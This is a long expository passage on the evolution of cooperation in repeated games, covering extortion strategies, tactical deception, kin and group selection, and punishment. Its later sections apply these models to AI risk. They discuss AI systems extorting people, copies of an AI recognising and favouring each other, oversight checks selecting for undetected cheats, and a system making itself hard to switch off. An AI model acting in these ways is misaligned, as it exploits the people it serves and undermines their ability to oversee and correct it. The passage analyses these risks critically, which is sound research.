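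The drawback of win-stay lose-shift is its weak defence against constant defectors. A win-stay lose-shift player facing one switches after every round and so cooperates half the time. With b = 3 and c = 1, the defector earns 3 in every other round, or 1.5 on average, less than the 2 that win-stay lose-shift players earn together. The strategy keeps defectors out if w is above c/(b − c), which is 1/2 here, compared with the 1/3 that tit-for-tat needs. With Axelrod's payoffs, a defector would earn 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. Because the defector gets its 5 first and the relationship may end at any time, defection always has a slightly higher expected payoff.

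People in laboratory experiments behave roughly as the theory predicts. According to Hilbe and colleagues, they cooperate more when they expect more rounds, when the benefit is large relative to the cost, and when errors are rare.

### How cooperation collapses

A population of tit-for-tat players can lose its ability to punish. If nobody makes mistakes, a player among them who always cooperates behaves exactly as they do and earns the same 20 points. Selection favors neither strategy, so the share of unconditional cooperators rises and falls by chance.

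A defector can exploit an unconditional cooperator in every round, for an expected total of 30 points, but gets only 3 from a tit-for-tat player. If unconditional cooperators make up a share y of the population, a rare defector earns 3 + 27y on average. Once y is above 63%, this exceeds the 20 points that the cooperating players earn, and defectors spread at the expense of the unconditional cooperators. If tit-for-tat players are still common enough when the unconditional cooperators have gone, they beat the defectors and the population recovers. If chance has already removed the tit-for-tat players, everybody ends up defecting.

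Mistakes speed up the decline of tit-for-tat. As *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* explains, unconditional cooperators do not get drawn into long cycles of retaliation, so selection favours them over tit-for-tat players until defectors appear. Win-stay lose-shift avoids this problem. A win-stay lose-shift player who accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator earns a payoff of 3 and keeps defecting, so unconditional cooperators do badly against this strategy.

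The cycle starts again when tit-for-tat gains a foothold among the defectors, by chance or through clustering. In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) found this cycle, from defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back, in finite populations with only these three strategies. They also found that the population can spend nearly all its time at tit-for-tat, even though constant defection is the only one of the three that does strictly better against itself than the others do against it.

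The population of 100 from the earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose that nobody makes mistakes and that new strategies appear so rarely that one takes over before the next appears. A lone unconditional cooperator takes over a population of tit-for-tat players 1% of the time. A lone defector takes over a population of unconditional cooperators about 64% of the time, and a lone tit-for-tat player takes over a population of defectors about 5% of the time. Tit-for-tat therefore lasts longest. In the long run the population plays tit-for-tat about 82% of the time, constant defection 17% and unconditional cooperation 1%. This means it cooperates most of the time, but cooperation repeatedly collapses.

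### Why no strategy is permanently safe

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that tit-for-tat shares this instability with every other pure strategy, meaning any strategy that involves no randomness. They thought this cast doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions.

A strategy has to specify what to do even in situations that never occur while everybody follows it. Tit-for-two-tats behaves exactly like tit-for-tat among tit-for-tat players, because nobody defects. But a few players may arrive who use suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and copies the partner afterwards. A tit-for-tat player and a suspicious player take turns defecting, and the tit-for-tat player earns 8.9 points over the relationship with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9. A tit-for-two-tats player overlooks the first defection,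 cooperates from then on and earns 17. As long as suspicious players keep turning up, tit-for-two-tats does better than tit-for-tat.

Boyd and Lorberbaum's result left open how serious the problem was, because a strategy that others can match but not beat might still last a very long time. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, showed that such strategies are also vulnerable. They proved that for every Nash equilibrium, a strategy to which no better reply exists once everybody has adopted it, there is a neutral mutant that can drift into the population and give a second mutant a selective advantage. They call this an indirect invasion. For example, unconditional cooperators can drift into a population playing tit-for-tat, and defectors can then invade.

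Constant defection is vulnerable in the same way. Suspicious tit-for-tat always defects against defectors, so it earns the same as they do and can drift into the population. A strategy that cooperates unconditionally for two rounds and then copies its partner can draw a suspicious player into lasting cooperation. This strategy earns 17 from each suspicious player and loses 1.9 to each defector, so it can spread once suspicious players make up about 10% of the population. Extortion strategies, which hold a player's gains at a fixed multiple of its partner's, can also drift into a population of defectors and open the way to cooperation.

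The theorem requires a large enough continuation probability and a game in which individual and collective interests conflict. It allows every deterministic strategy, however long its memory, and finite mixtures of such strategies. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) conclude that greater intelligence would not prevent the cycles, and they expect this to hold for any kind of machine. Their simulations started with everybody defecting and let strategies mutate without any limit on their complexity. Populations of 512 and 1,024 moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. In the 2016 simulations, indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of changes of equilibrium when the population was above 500, and for up to 100% when it was 1,000.

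The theorem also assumes that players never make mistakes, so it is less general than the word "every" suggests. Mistakes lead to situations that would otherwise never arise, where strategies that looked identical earn different payoffs. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

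Tit-for-tat fails this test. When w is above c/b, cooperating after a partner's accidental defection would restore the relationship and earn more than retaliating. Constant defection passes, and so does win-stay lose-shift when w is above c/(b − c), as it is with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9. A cooperative strategy can therefore be stable even when players make mistakes. But if mistakes are very rare, the payoff differences they create are very small, and in a small population chance may outweigh those differences.

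Instability does not determine how much cooperation there will be. Imhof and colleagues could get a population that nearly always played tit-for-tat, but they allowed only three strategies. In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) allowed any strategy that a machine with a finite number of internal states can carry out. They found perpetual oscillations and concluded that direct reciprocity alone does not produce high levels of cooperation. Van Veelen and Garcia had been somewhat more optimistic in *In and Out of Equilibrium* (2010), where they expected populations to be reasonably cooperative on average because of the kinds of strategies that indirect invasions favour.

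The average level of cooperation depends on how long each phase lasts, which in turn depends on which new strategies appear and how often. Cooperation may last a very long time if unconditional cooperators rarely appear, and defection may last just as long if reciprocators rarely appear. García and van Veelen therefore argue that how players explore new strategies matters more for cooperation than how sophisticated the strategies are.

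## Extortion and deception: profiting from a partner who cooperates

A constant defector gets help from a tit-for-tat player only once. A player who usually cooperates and defects now and then can keep its partner's help for much longer and still come out ahead. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that in a long repeated game, one player can adopt a rule that fixes the relation between the two players' scores, whatever the other player does. An extortion strategy uses such a rule to hold a player's gains at a fixed multiple of its partner's.

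### How one player can fix the ratio of the gains

Press and Dyson worked with memory-one strategies, which depend only on what the two players did in the previous round. Such a strategy can be written as four probabilities, the player's chances of cooperating after both players cooperated, after it cooperated and its partner defected, after it defected and its partner cooperated, and after both defected. In that order, tit-for-tat is 1, 0, 1, 0, and win-stay lose-shift is 1, 0, 0, 1.

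With Axelrod's payoffs (5 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector), one extortion strategy, Extort-2, cooperates with probability 8/9 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 1/3 after exploiting its partner and 0 after mutual defection. Like tit-for-tat, it never cooperates after mutual defection. Unlike tit-for-tat, it sometimes defects after mutual cooperation, and it usually defects again after exploiting its partner.

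If its partner always cooperates, the extortioner defects with probability 1/9 after a round of mutual cooperation and returns to cooperation with probability 1/3 after a round in which it defected. Its spells of cooperation therefore last nine rounds on average and its spells of defection last three, so it defects in a quarter of all rounds. It earns 3 × 3/4 + 5 × 1/4 = 3.5 per round, more than the 3 it would earn from mutual cooperation. The partner earns 3 × 3/4 = 2.25.

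The partner can do nothing to improve on 2.25. These are the long-run scores per round against four kinds of partner:

| Partner | Extortioner's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Plays win-stay lose-shift | 2.25 | 1.63 |
| Tosses a coin each round | 2.47 | 1.74 |
| Always cooperates | 3.5 | 2.25 |

Mutual defection gives each player a score of 1, and in every row the extortioner's score exceeds 1 by twice as much as its partner's. The partner can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's even more.

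Press and Dyson proved this with the determinants of matrices, so game theorists call all such rules zero-determinant strategies. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a more elementary proof. It starts from the fact that the extortioner's chance of cooperating cannot keep rising or keep falling, because it must stay between 0 and 1. Over a long game, the rises and falls must cancel out. The table shows the change that follows each possible round, along with each player's gain above 1 in that round:

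| Who cooperated | Change in the extortioner's chance of cooperating | Extortioner's gain | Partner's gain | Extortioner's gain minus twice the partner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 to 8/9, or −1/9 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Only the extortioner | 1 to 1/2, or −1/2 | −1 | 4 | −9 |
| Only the partner | 0 to 1/3, or +1/3 | 4 | −1 | 6 |
| Neither | 0 to 0, or 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every number in the last column is 18 times the change in the second column. The changes average zero over a long game, so the last column does too, and the extortioner's average gain is therefore exactly twice its partner's. The partner's strategy affects only how often each row occurs, not the numbers in it.

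A longer memory does not help the partner either. Press and Dyson showed that for any strategy with a longer memory, there is one with a memory as short as the extortioner's that would produce the same scores.

If an extortioner demands three times its partner's gain instead of double, its best score is 3.73 and its partner's is 1.91. As the multiple grows, the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33, but its partner's approaches 1. The partner then gains almost nothing by cooperating rather than defecting, which limits how much the extortioner can usefully demand.

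A player can also use a zero-determinant strategy to set its partner's score at any value between 1 and 3, although it can't set its own. Press found these strategies by accident. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, he recalls that his program to search for stable strategies kept crashing. The program assumed that a player's strategy always affects its own score, but it doesn't when the opponent is setting that score.

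### Extortioners in a population

Press and Dyson called an opponent "evolutionary" if it was a single player who adjusts its strategy to raise its own score and ignores the other player's aims. In the Edge discussion, Sigmund and Nowak objected that such a player adapts but does not evolve, because evolution happens to populations. A successful strategy in a population meets more and more copies of itself, and extortioners do badly together. Two Extort-2 players must each gain twice as much as the other, which is possible only if neither gains anything. Sooner or later they defect in the same round, and after that neither cooperates again, so each earns 1.

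Extortioners can still profit from unconditional cooperators. A rare Extort-2 player among cooperators earns 3.5 while they earn 3, so extortioners spread. Once extortioners are common, they earn only 1 against each other, while a rare cooperator earns 2.25, so cooperators spread. The population settles at two extortioners for every five cooperators, as in a snowdrift game, and everybody earns 2.79 on average.

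Win-stay lose-shift players are much harder to exploit. An extortioner among them earns 2.25 while its partner earns 1.63, but win-stay lose-shift players earn 3 from one another, so the extortioner leaves fewer copies. Win-stay lose-shift would replace Extort-2 in a large population whatever their starting shares.

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, obtained the same result with a strategy that holds its partner's score at 2. In direct play it beats win-stay lose-shift by 2.45 to 2, but it goes extinct because win-stay lose-shift players earn 3 each when they play one another. They also started simulated populations of 1,024 with this strategy and let it mutate. Over about 500 generations it evolved into a much more forgiving strategy that cooperated almost half the time after mutual defection.

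Extortioners would do better if they could recognise one another. Adami and Hintze considered players who hold strangers' scores at 2 but cooperate with their own kind. Such players replace constant defectors once they make up more than 20% of the population. Adami and Hintze expected the advantage to be short-lived, because opponents would evolve ways to counter the recognition, such as imitating the signal. Copies of one AI system might recognise each other more reliably, in which case the advantage could last longer.

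The most successful zero-determinant strategies in large populations were generous. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) define a generous player as one that loses more than its partner, relative to full cooperation, whenever the two fall short of it. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, mutual cooperation gives each player 2. A generous player might hold its partner's loss at 60% of its own, so that if the generous player gets 1, the partner gets 1.4. It never outscores its partner, but a partner who exploits it also gets less than 2, and two generous players get 2 each.

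A player can be too generous. Stewart and Plotkin found that, in a population of 100, a generous strategy can resist every alternative only if the partner's loss is at least 51% of the generous player's. The limit is one half in very large populations. That limit follows from the rule that, while a new strategy is spreading, about a third of encounters on average are with newcomers. Residents then suffer their loss in a third of their encounters, and newcomers suffer their smaller loss in two-thirds of theirs. The newcomers have no advantage if their loss per encounter is at least half the residents'. The rule again assumes that payoffs have only a slight effect on copying.

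In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, populations of 100 that began with extortion moved to generosity when they could use only zero-determinant strategies. When the researchers then allowed any memory-one strategy to appear, all but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the generous strategies that resist invasion as would be expected by chance.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund also found that selection does not favour extortion in large populations. Extortioners can still help restore cooperation, because once they have drifted into a population of defectors, win-stay lose-shift players can replace them. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* similarly describes extortion as a temporary step that helps a large population move from selfish strategies to generous ones, before cooperation collapses and the cycle starts again.

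Extortion does succeed in very small populations, because outscoring one's neighbours matters more there than earning a high score. In a population of one Extort-2 player and one win-stay lose-shift player, the extortioner scores 2.25 and the other player 1.63. If a second win-stay lose-shift player joins, the two of them average 2.31 and the extortioner falls behind. In Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, which allowed every memory-one strategy, extortion did poorly in populations larger than 10.

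### When one side changes more slowly

Extortioners never face one another if they play only against members of a different population. Buyers deal with sellers, for example, and animals with the microbes that live inside them. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated a host species and its symbionts, with each host playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own group of symbionts.

An extortionate host makes constant cooperation its symbionts' best reply, so cooperative symbionts spread. The host could then earn more by always defecting, since with Axelrod's payoffs this earns 5 against a constant cooperator, while extortion earns 3.5. But if hosts switch to constant defection, the symbionts stop cooperating and the hosts lose what they had gained, so extortion lasts only if hosts are slow to change.

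When hosts and symbionts evolved at similar speeds, neither side extorted the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they did well at first by adjusting to their hosts, but in the long run the hosts evolved extortion strategies and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. Biologists call an advantage for the slower-evolving side the Red King effect.

People change slowly, and developers can change AI systems quickly, so this result could favor people, but only if they made their cooperation conditional and held to that even when it left them worse off. If people consistently refused to use systems that served them badly, developers would keep adjusting the systems until they served people well, and people would get most of the benefit. Changing slowly would not be enough by itself, because a host that always cooperated with every symbiont would only feed the defectors.

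The comparison is also weak because each symbiont's reproduction depended on its dealings with one host, whereas an AI system can lose the users it exploits and still spread among others. The game also gives both sides the same power to hurt each other by defecting, but people would have little to bargain with if AI systems no longer needed anything from them.

People may not be the slower side to adapt, either. A company may release new models often, but each released model can follow the same rule for as long as it is in use, while the people who deal with it adjust every day. The model would then be the stubborn player. Press and Dyson advised an extortioner facing a partner who merely adapts to leave the strategy unchanged.

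Learning programs can discover extortion for themselves. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that agents trained to anticipate how a partner learns ended up extorting partners that simply learned to raise their own scores. Two extorting agents may instead push each other towards cooperation, as happened in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) when researchers taught agents to extort and then trained them against each other.

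The outcome also depends on the steering agent's goal. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained one language-model agent to influence how another learned. When the first agent got its highest reward for mutual cooperation, every run ended in mutual cooperation, while pairs without such an agent ended in mutual defection.

### How people respond to extortion

A partner who understands that the extortioner can change its strategy may also refuse to cooperate until the terms improve. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The partner gives up some payoff by refusing, and refusal works only if the extortioner notices it and can respond by offering better terms.

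Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether people would refuse to be extorted. They had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, two extortionate and two generous. The students did not know that their opponent was a program or how long the game would last. The payoffs were Axelrod's, in units of ten cents, so mutual cooperation paid €0.30 and mutual defection €0.10.

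Both extortionate programs earned more than the students who played against them, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs. The extortionate programs averaged 19 and 21 cents a round, and the generous ones 24 cents. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 68% against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 facing a generous program.

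The students lost money by refusing to cooperate. Against the harsher extortioner, a student who cooperated in every round would have earned about 19 cents a round and the program 37, but the students actually earned about 13. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski estimated that reducing cooperation by 10% cost a student 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9. They interpret the refusals as a form of punishment, and more than half of the students said in a questionnaire that a concern for equality had affected their choices.

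The students cooperated much more with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones, although the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar financial incentives to cooperate. Having too little time to learn that cooperating paid would not explain this difference. However, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) later found a laboratory setting in which extortion paid better, so people can't be relied on to resist extortion in every setting.

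### Is extortion "often successful"?

These findings bear on a warning in Hendrycks's widely used textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), that AI agents could use extortion to gain resources or power. The book cites the repeated prisoner's dilemma as evidence, and *Game Theory*, a page on its website, describes extortion strategies as "often successful" in that game.

That is true of single matches, since no opponent can outscore an extortioner, but it is misleading about which strategies spread. The textbook itself says, more carefully, that extortion strategies rarely win tournaments, do badly against each other, and can do well in small groups. It also warns that a small number of powerful AI agents might deal mainly with one another, a concern that fits Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's results.

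Two of its other statements are harder to defend. It says that extortion is particularly successful if social dynamics resemble evolution by natural selection, but evolutionary models of large, well-mixed populations suggest the opposite. It also says that extortion strategies seldom die out. They do persist among unconditional cooperators, but win-stay lose-shift players eliminate them. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them, so a strategy's success depends on the strategies it plays against.

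Hendrycks's stronger evidence comes from outside the game. Criminals make large sums from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and terrorist groups take hostages for money. These extortioners seldom have to deal with each other, so they are more like the host population than like players in a single population.

The game also leaves out threats. An Extort-2 player can harm its partner only by withholding help, whereas a kidnapper threatens a harm that the victim would not otherwise face. Hendrycks goes on to imagine AI systems that release a slow-acting pathogen and sell the cure, or that threaten to torture simulated minds. Whether such threats would work depends on what AI systems could do and whether victims would give in, and the mathematics of zero-determinant strategies can't settle either question.

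### How cooperation creates a reason to deceive

An extortioner's partner can see every defection. A cheat that could hide its defections would not need to offer anything in return. Conditional cooperation gives cheats a reason to hide their defections, because if people help only those who seem to help others, cheats benefit from seeming helpful.

*Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) models this argument with three types of player. Conditional cooperators try to help only other cooperators. Honest defectors never help and don't hide it. Tactical deceivers never help either, but give up some of their payoff to hide it.

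Suppose again that b = 3 and c = 1. Conditional cooperators mistakenly help honest defectors 20% of the time, and hiding a defection reduces a deceiver's payoff by 0.3. In a population of conditional cooperators, each cooperator earns 2 and an honest defector earns only 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. A deceiver who succeeds 80% of the time also gets help by mistake in a fifth of the remaining cases, so it is helped 84% of the time and earns 3 × 0.84 − 0.3 = 2.22. Deceivers therefore spread through this population, although honest defectors could not.

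As deceivers take over, they run out of cooperators to deceive. Each still loses 0.3 but gains nothing from it, so honest defectors, who avoid this loss, replace them. Neither cooperation nor deception remains. With these numbers, this happens if the trick works more than about 71% of the time. If cooperators catch deceivers more than about 29% of the time, deceivers cannot spread and cooperation survives.

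Deception can last if it becomes less effective as it becomes more common, because cooperators learn what to look for. McNally and Jackson considered a trick that always works when deceivers are very rare and never works when everyone is a deceiver. With the same numbers, the population settles at about 60% cooperators and 40% deceivers, and both earn 0.94 on average. Honest defectors would earn 0.36, so they cannot spread.

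The model does not require the deceiver to have any intentions. *The evolution of deception* describes deception by both natural and artificial agents as behaviour that looks cooperative to its target but is not. If people kept the AI systems that passed their checks and discarded the ones they caught cheating, they would remove the crude cheats and keep any whose cheating the checks missed. The checks would not have to catch every deception. In the example above, cooperation is safe from deceivers if cooperators see through about three tricks in ten, but that share rises if deceiving lowers the deceiver's payoff by less.

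McNally and Jackson tested their model's prediction that members of primate species that cooperate in more ways should deceive one another more often. They scored 24 species from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young, and compared the scores with researchers' reports of deception. The more cooperative species had more reports of deception, even after adjusting for brain size, how closely the species were related and how much each had been studied.

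Most of the reports were anecdotes, however, and observers may have been more inclined to see trickery in some species than in others. The comparison also cannot show whether cooperation led to deception or whether a complicated social life encouraged both. McNally and Jackson regard the comparison as initial support for their hypothesis.

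## Kinship, reputation, groups and punishment, and whether they would protect people

Defectors take over the donation game because they receive help as often as cooperators do. Cooperators can survive if most of their help goes to other cooperators, and meeting the same partner again is only one way to arrange that. *Human cooperation* (2013) defines a mechanism for the evolution of cooperation as a structure of interaction that can make selection favour cooperating over defecting. The structure consists of how individuals meet to earn payoffs and how they compete to reproduce.

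### Nowak's five rules

In 2006 Nowak reviewed five such mechanisms and gave a condition for each. As before, b is the benefit of help and c is its cost.

| Mechanism | Condition | Why cooperators can spread | If b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | r > c/b | Relatives are likely to carry the same cooperative trait | Relatedness r above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity | w > c/b | The partner can return the help later | Chance w of another round above 1/3 |
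| Indirect reciprocity | q > c/b | Others hear of the help and reward it | Chance q of knowing a player's reputation above 1/3 |
| Network reciprocity | b/c > k | Cooperators form clusters and help one another | Fewer than 3 neighbours (k) on average |
| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m | Groups of cooperators outgrow other groups | Maximum group size n less than twice the number of groups m |

Under Hamilton's rule, named after W. D. Hamilton, kin selection favours helping a relative when the relative's gain, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. Relatedness is the probability that two individuals share a gene by descent, which is 1/2 for brothers and 1/8 for cousins. A brother must therefore gain more than twice what the helper loses, and a cousin more than eight times what the helper loses. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had joked that he would jump into a river to save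 two brothers or eight cousins.

The replicator equation shows where the rule comes from. Suppose that a cooperator's partner is more likely to be a cooperator than a defector's partner is, by a margin of r. Cooperators then receive rb more than defectors on average and pay c, so their share changes at this rate:

dx/dt = (rb − c) x(1 − x)

When partners meet at random, r is zero and the equation is the same as in the donation game. Cooperators spread when rb is larger than c.

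Tit-for-tat players rely on direct reciprocity, whereas indirect reciprocity works between players who never meet again. Suppose that helping costs the helper c and gives the recipient b, and that everyone in a population helps unless they know that the other player is a defector. A cooperator earns b − c. If each player has a probability q of knowing about a defector, the defector earns (1 − q)b, so cooperators do better if qb is greater than c. Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to money. Indirect reciprocity also requires players to spread news about one another, and he thinks that only humans practice it in its full complexity, because gossip requires language.

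Reputation is hard to judge, because a player who refuses to help a defector looks like a defector to anyone who sees only the refusal. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that selection and mutation in their model led to a simple norm that solves this problem. Under this norm, a player earns a good reputation by helping someone good or refusing someone bad, and a bad reputation by refusing someone good or helping someone bad.

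In network reciprocity, players interact only with their neighbours, as in Nowak and May's grid model. When a neighbour copies a cooperator, the cooperator gains a helper. That helper makes up half of the cooperator's neighbours if it has two, but only a hundredth if it has a hundred. The rule that having fewer neighbours favours cooperation assumes that payoffs have only a slight effect on copying, and it can change with how players copy one another.

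The group rule describes a population of m groups, each with at most n members. Members reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, and their offspring stay in the group. A full group sometimes splits in two, and another group then dies out. Defectors outbreed cooperators inside any mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often. With ten groups of up to 10 members, selection favours cooperation only if help is worth more than twice its cost. With two groups of up to 100, help must be worth more than 51 times its cost.

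### Selection within groups and between them

George Price's equation makes the opposing effects of selection within and between groups easier to follow. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that it splits any change in the average of a trait into two parts. One is the effect of selection, which is the covariance between the trait and fitness. The other is the average difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, weighted by the parents' fitness.

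The same equation applies if groups take the place of parents. Let p be the share of cooperators in a group, Δp the change in that share, and w the group's growth relative to the average group. *The Price Equation Program* gives this form:

change in the average p = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp)

Cov(w, p) is the effect of selection between groups, and it is positive if groups with more cooperators grow faster. E(wΔp), the average of w times Δp, is the effect of selection within groups.

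In a simple example, two groups have 100 members each, with 80 cooperators in group A and 20 in group B. Everyone has a baseline fitness of 1, and each cooperator gives up 1 unit of fitness to provide a total benefit of 3, spread evenly over its own group. Each member therefore receives 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 in group A and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
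| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Cooperator's fitness | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.04 on average |
| Defector's fitness | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.96 on average |
| Cooperators afterwards | 192 of 260 (74%) | 12 of 140 (9%) | 204 of 400 (51%) |

The share of cooperators falls within both groups but rises overall, because most cooperators live in the group that grows faster. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

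Group A grows 1.3 times as much as the average group, and group B 0.7 times. Each group's growth and its share of cooperators both differ from the average by 0.3, in the same direction, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The other term is the average of 1.3 × (−0.062) and 0.7 × (−0.114), which are both about −0.08. Selection between groups adds 9 percentage points to the share of cooperators and selection within groups removes 8, which leaves a gain of 1.

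The gain does not last. If the two groups stay separate and keep growing in the same way, the overall share of cooperators reaches 53% in the second generation, then falls to 51% and then 43%, because group B has lost its cooperators and defectors are spreading in group A. If everybody is instead mixed and divided at random into two new groups, the share drops to 39% in one generation, because both groups start with about 51% cooperators and neither outgrows the other.

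Something therefore has to keep the groups different. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* applied the Price equation to cooperators that die in the act of helping. The result was negative when the groups had similar shares of cooperators, and positive when the groups were so small that most contained only one type. The sign changed at an average of about 1.5 individuals per group. Space can also separate altruists from others. In *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, selection within colonies tended to work against altruism, so selection among colonies had to make up for the loss.

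Hamilton's rule gives the same answer for the two groups. The average cooperator lives in a group with 68% cooperators, and the average defector in one with 32%. The difference, 0.36, is the relatedness r. Cooperators receive 0.36 × 3 = 1.08 more than defectors and lose 1 by cooperating, so they spread even without family ties.

Biologists argued for decades about whether kin selection or group selection explains altruism. According to Gardner, the Price equation largely settled the debate by showing that they are two ways of dividing up the same total. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues disagree, and have compared the equation to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to hear exactly that. But the equation cannot predict anything by itself. In the example above, the fitness values came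 from the donation game, and the equation only sorted them.

### Punishment and who pays for it

Cooperators can also make defection unprofitable by punishing it. In the earlier public goods game with five players, everyone earns 2 if all contribute, while a lone defector earns 2.4 and leaves the other four with 1.4 each. Suppose each contributor can give up 0.1 to reduce the defector's earnings by 0.3. If all four do so, the defector ends up with 1.2, less than the 2 it would have earned by contributing.

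But a contributor who leaves the punishing to the other three saves 0.1 and earns 1.4, while the punishers earn 1.3. Economists call such players second-order free riders. When nobody defects, punishers and second-order free riders earn the same, and chance can remove the punishers, just as it can remove tit-for-tat players from a population of unconditional cooperators. A rare defector in a large population earns 2.4 minus 1.2 times the share of contributors who punish. Once that share falls below a third, defecting again earns more than contributing.

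For this reason, a model of punishment needs something else to sustain the punishers. Nowak does not count punishment as a separate mechanism, and notes that every evolutionary model of it up to 2006 relied on indirect reciprocity, group selection or network reciprocity. In the example, group selection could sustain punishers fairly easily. A group that punishes can keep earning 2 per member, while earnings in a group that has stopped punishing fall towards zero, and punishers lose very little to free riders as long as defectors are rare.

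Punishers can also act together. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that the weaker members of a human group join forces against anyone who tries to dominate them, which he called a reverse dominance hierarchy. Hendrycks draws on his account. In capuchin monkeys, as in many other species, the strongest male eats first, has others groom him whenever he likes and mates with the females he chooses. Humans also seek to dominate one another, but weapons make it easier for weaker members to resist, since a small person with a pistol can defeat a much stronger one.

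Such a coalition fails if one member is stronger than all the others combined. It may also change bullies' behaviour without changing their desires. Boehm noted that predatory people usually restrain themselves for fear of punishment, although "their poison sacs remain intact", and they pass their inclinations on to their children. Punishment therefore favours people who behave well only when others are watching, as well as people who always behave well.

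### What people would have to offer

Hendrycks (2023) accepts that reciprocity, kinship, groups and moral reasoning support cooperation among humans and other animals. But he argues that they would lead AI systems to cooperate with one another and not with people, because people and AI systems would not be similar enough, equal enough or dependent enough on each other. He considers rewards, consciences and coalitions against bullies more promising.

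The paper does not discuss network reciprocity, but Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could maintain thousands or even millions of relationships at once, compared with the 100 to 200 that a human brain can manage. If so, network reciprocity would do little for anyone, because an agent with a thousand neighbours would have to give help worth more than a thousand times what it gave up, whether those neighbours were people or other AI systems.

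Hendrycks argues that direct reciprocity makes sense only while people can still benefit AI systems, and that systems far more capable than any person would gain little by working with us. He compares people to ravens, which humans rarely cooperate with because the two have no strong reciprocal relationship. AI systems could still gain by cooperating with one another.

However, the condition for reciprocity can hold between parties of unequal ability. Nowak requires only that each side can give help that benefits the receiver more than it harms the giver. Suppose an AI system loses 0.1 by helping a person and gains 0.5 when the person helps it. Against a person who plays tit-for-tat, the system gains 0.4 in every round if it cooperates, but 0.5 only in the first round if it defects. Cooperating is better if w is above 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Greater ability could even make cooperation easier to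 sustain, by reducing what the system loses when it helps.

The weak point is the 0.5, which is what the system would lose if the person stopped helping. If another AI system could supply the same thing just as easily, the loss would be zero and the person would have no leverage over the system. The 0.1 must also include the value of whatever else the system could have done with its time. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore follows if AI systems can replace everything people offer them, but a gap in ability alone does not show that they can.

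Having something to offer protects a partner only if it also has a sanction it can use without doing itself too much harm. A cow gives milk in return for feed and shelter, but it cannot withhold its milk until the farmer treats it better. It is in much the same position as an unconditional cooperator facing an extortioner. At present people can stop paying for an AI system, cut off its computers or switch it off. Hendrycks warns that a system could make itself hard to switch off if its operators came to rely on it for their livelihood or basic needs, because switching it off would then harm them too. The students who refused to cooperate with extortionate programs did accept a loss, but it was only a few cents a round.

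Very unequal partnerships can last. Most reef-building corals contain algae, which they shelter and supply with the compounds needed for photosynthesis. In return, the algae give up as much as 90% of the organic material they make. Hendrycks suggests from this example that people and AI systems might live together on unequal terms. But he expects that people would have to impose such an arrangement, and that selection would work against it because AI systems could work more efficiently without us.

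### Reputation among whom?

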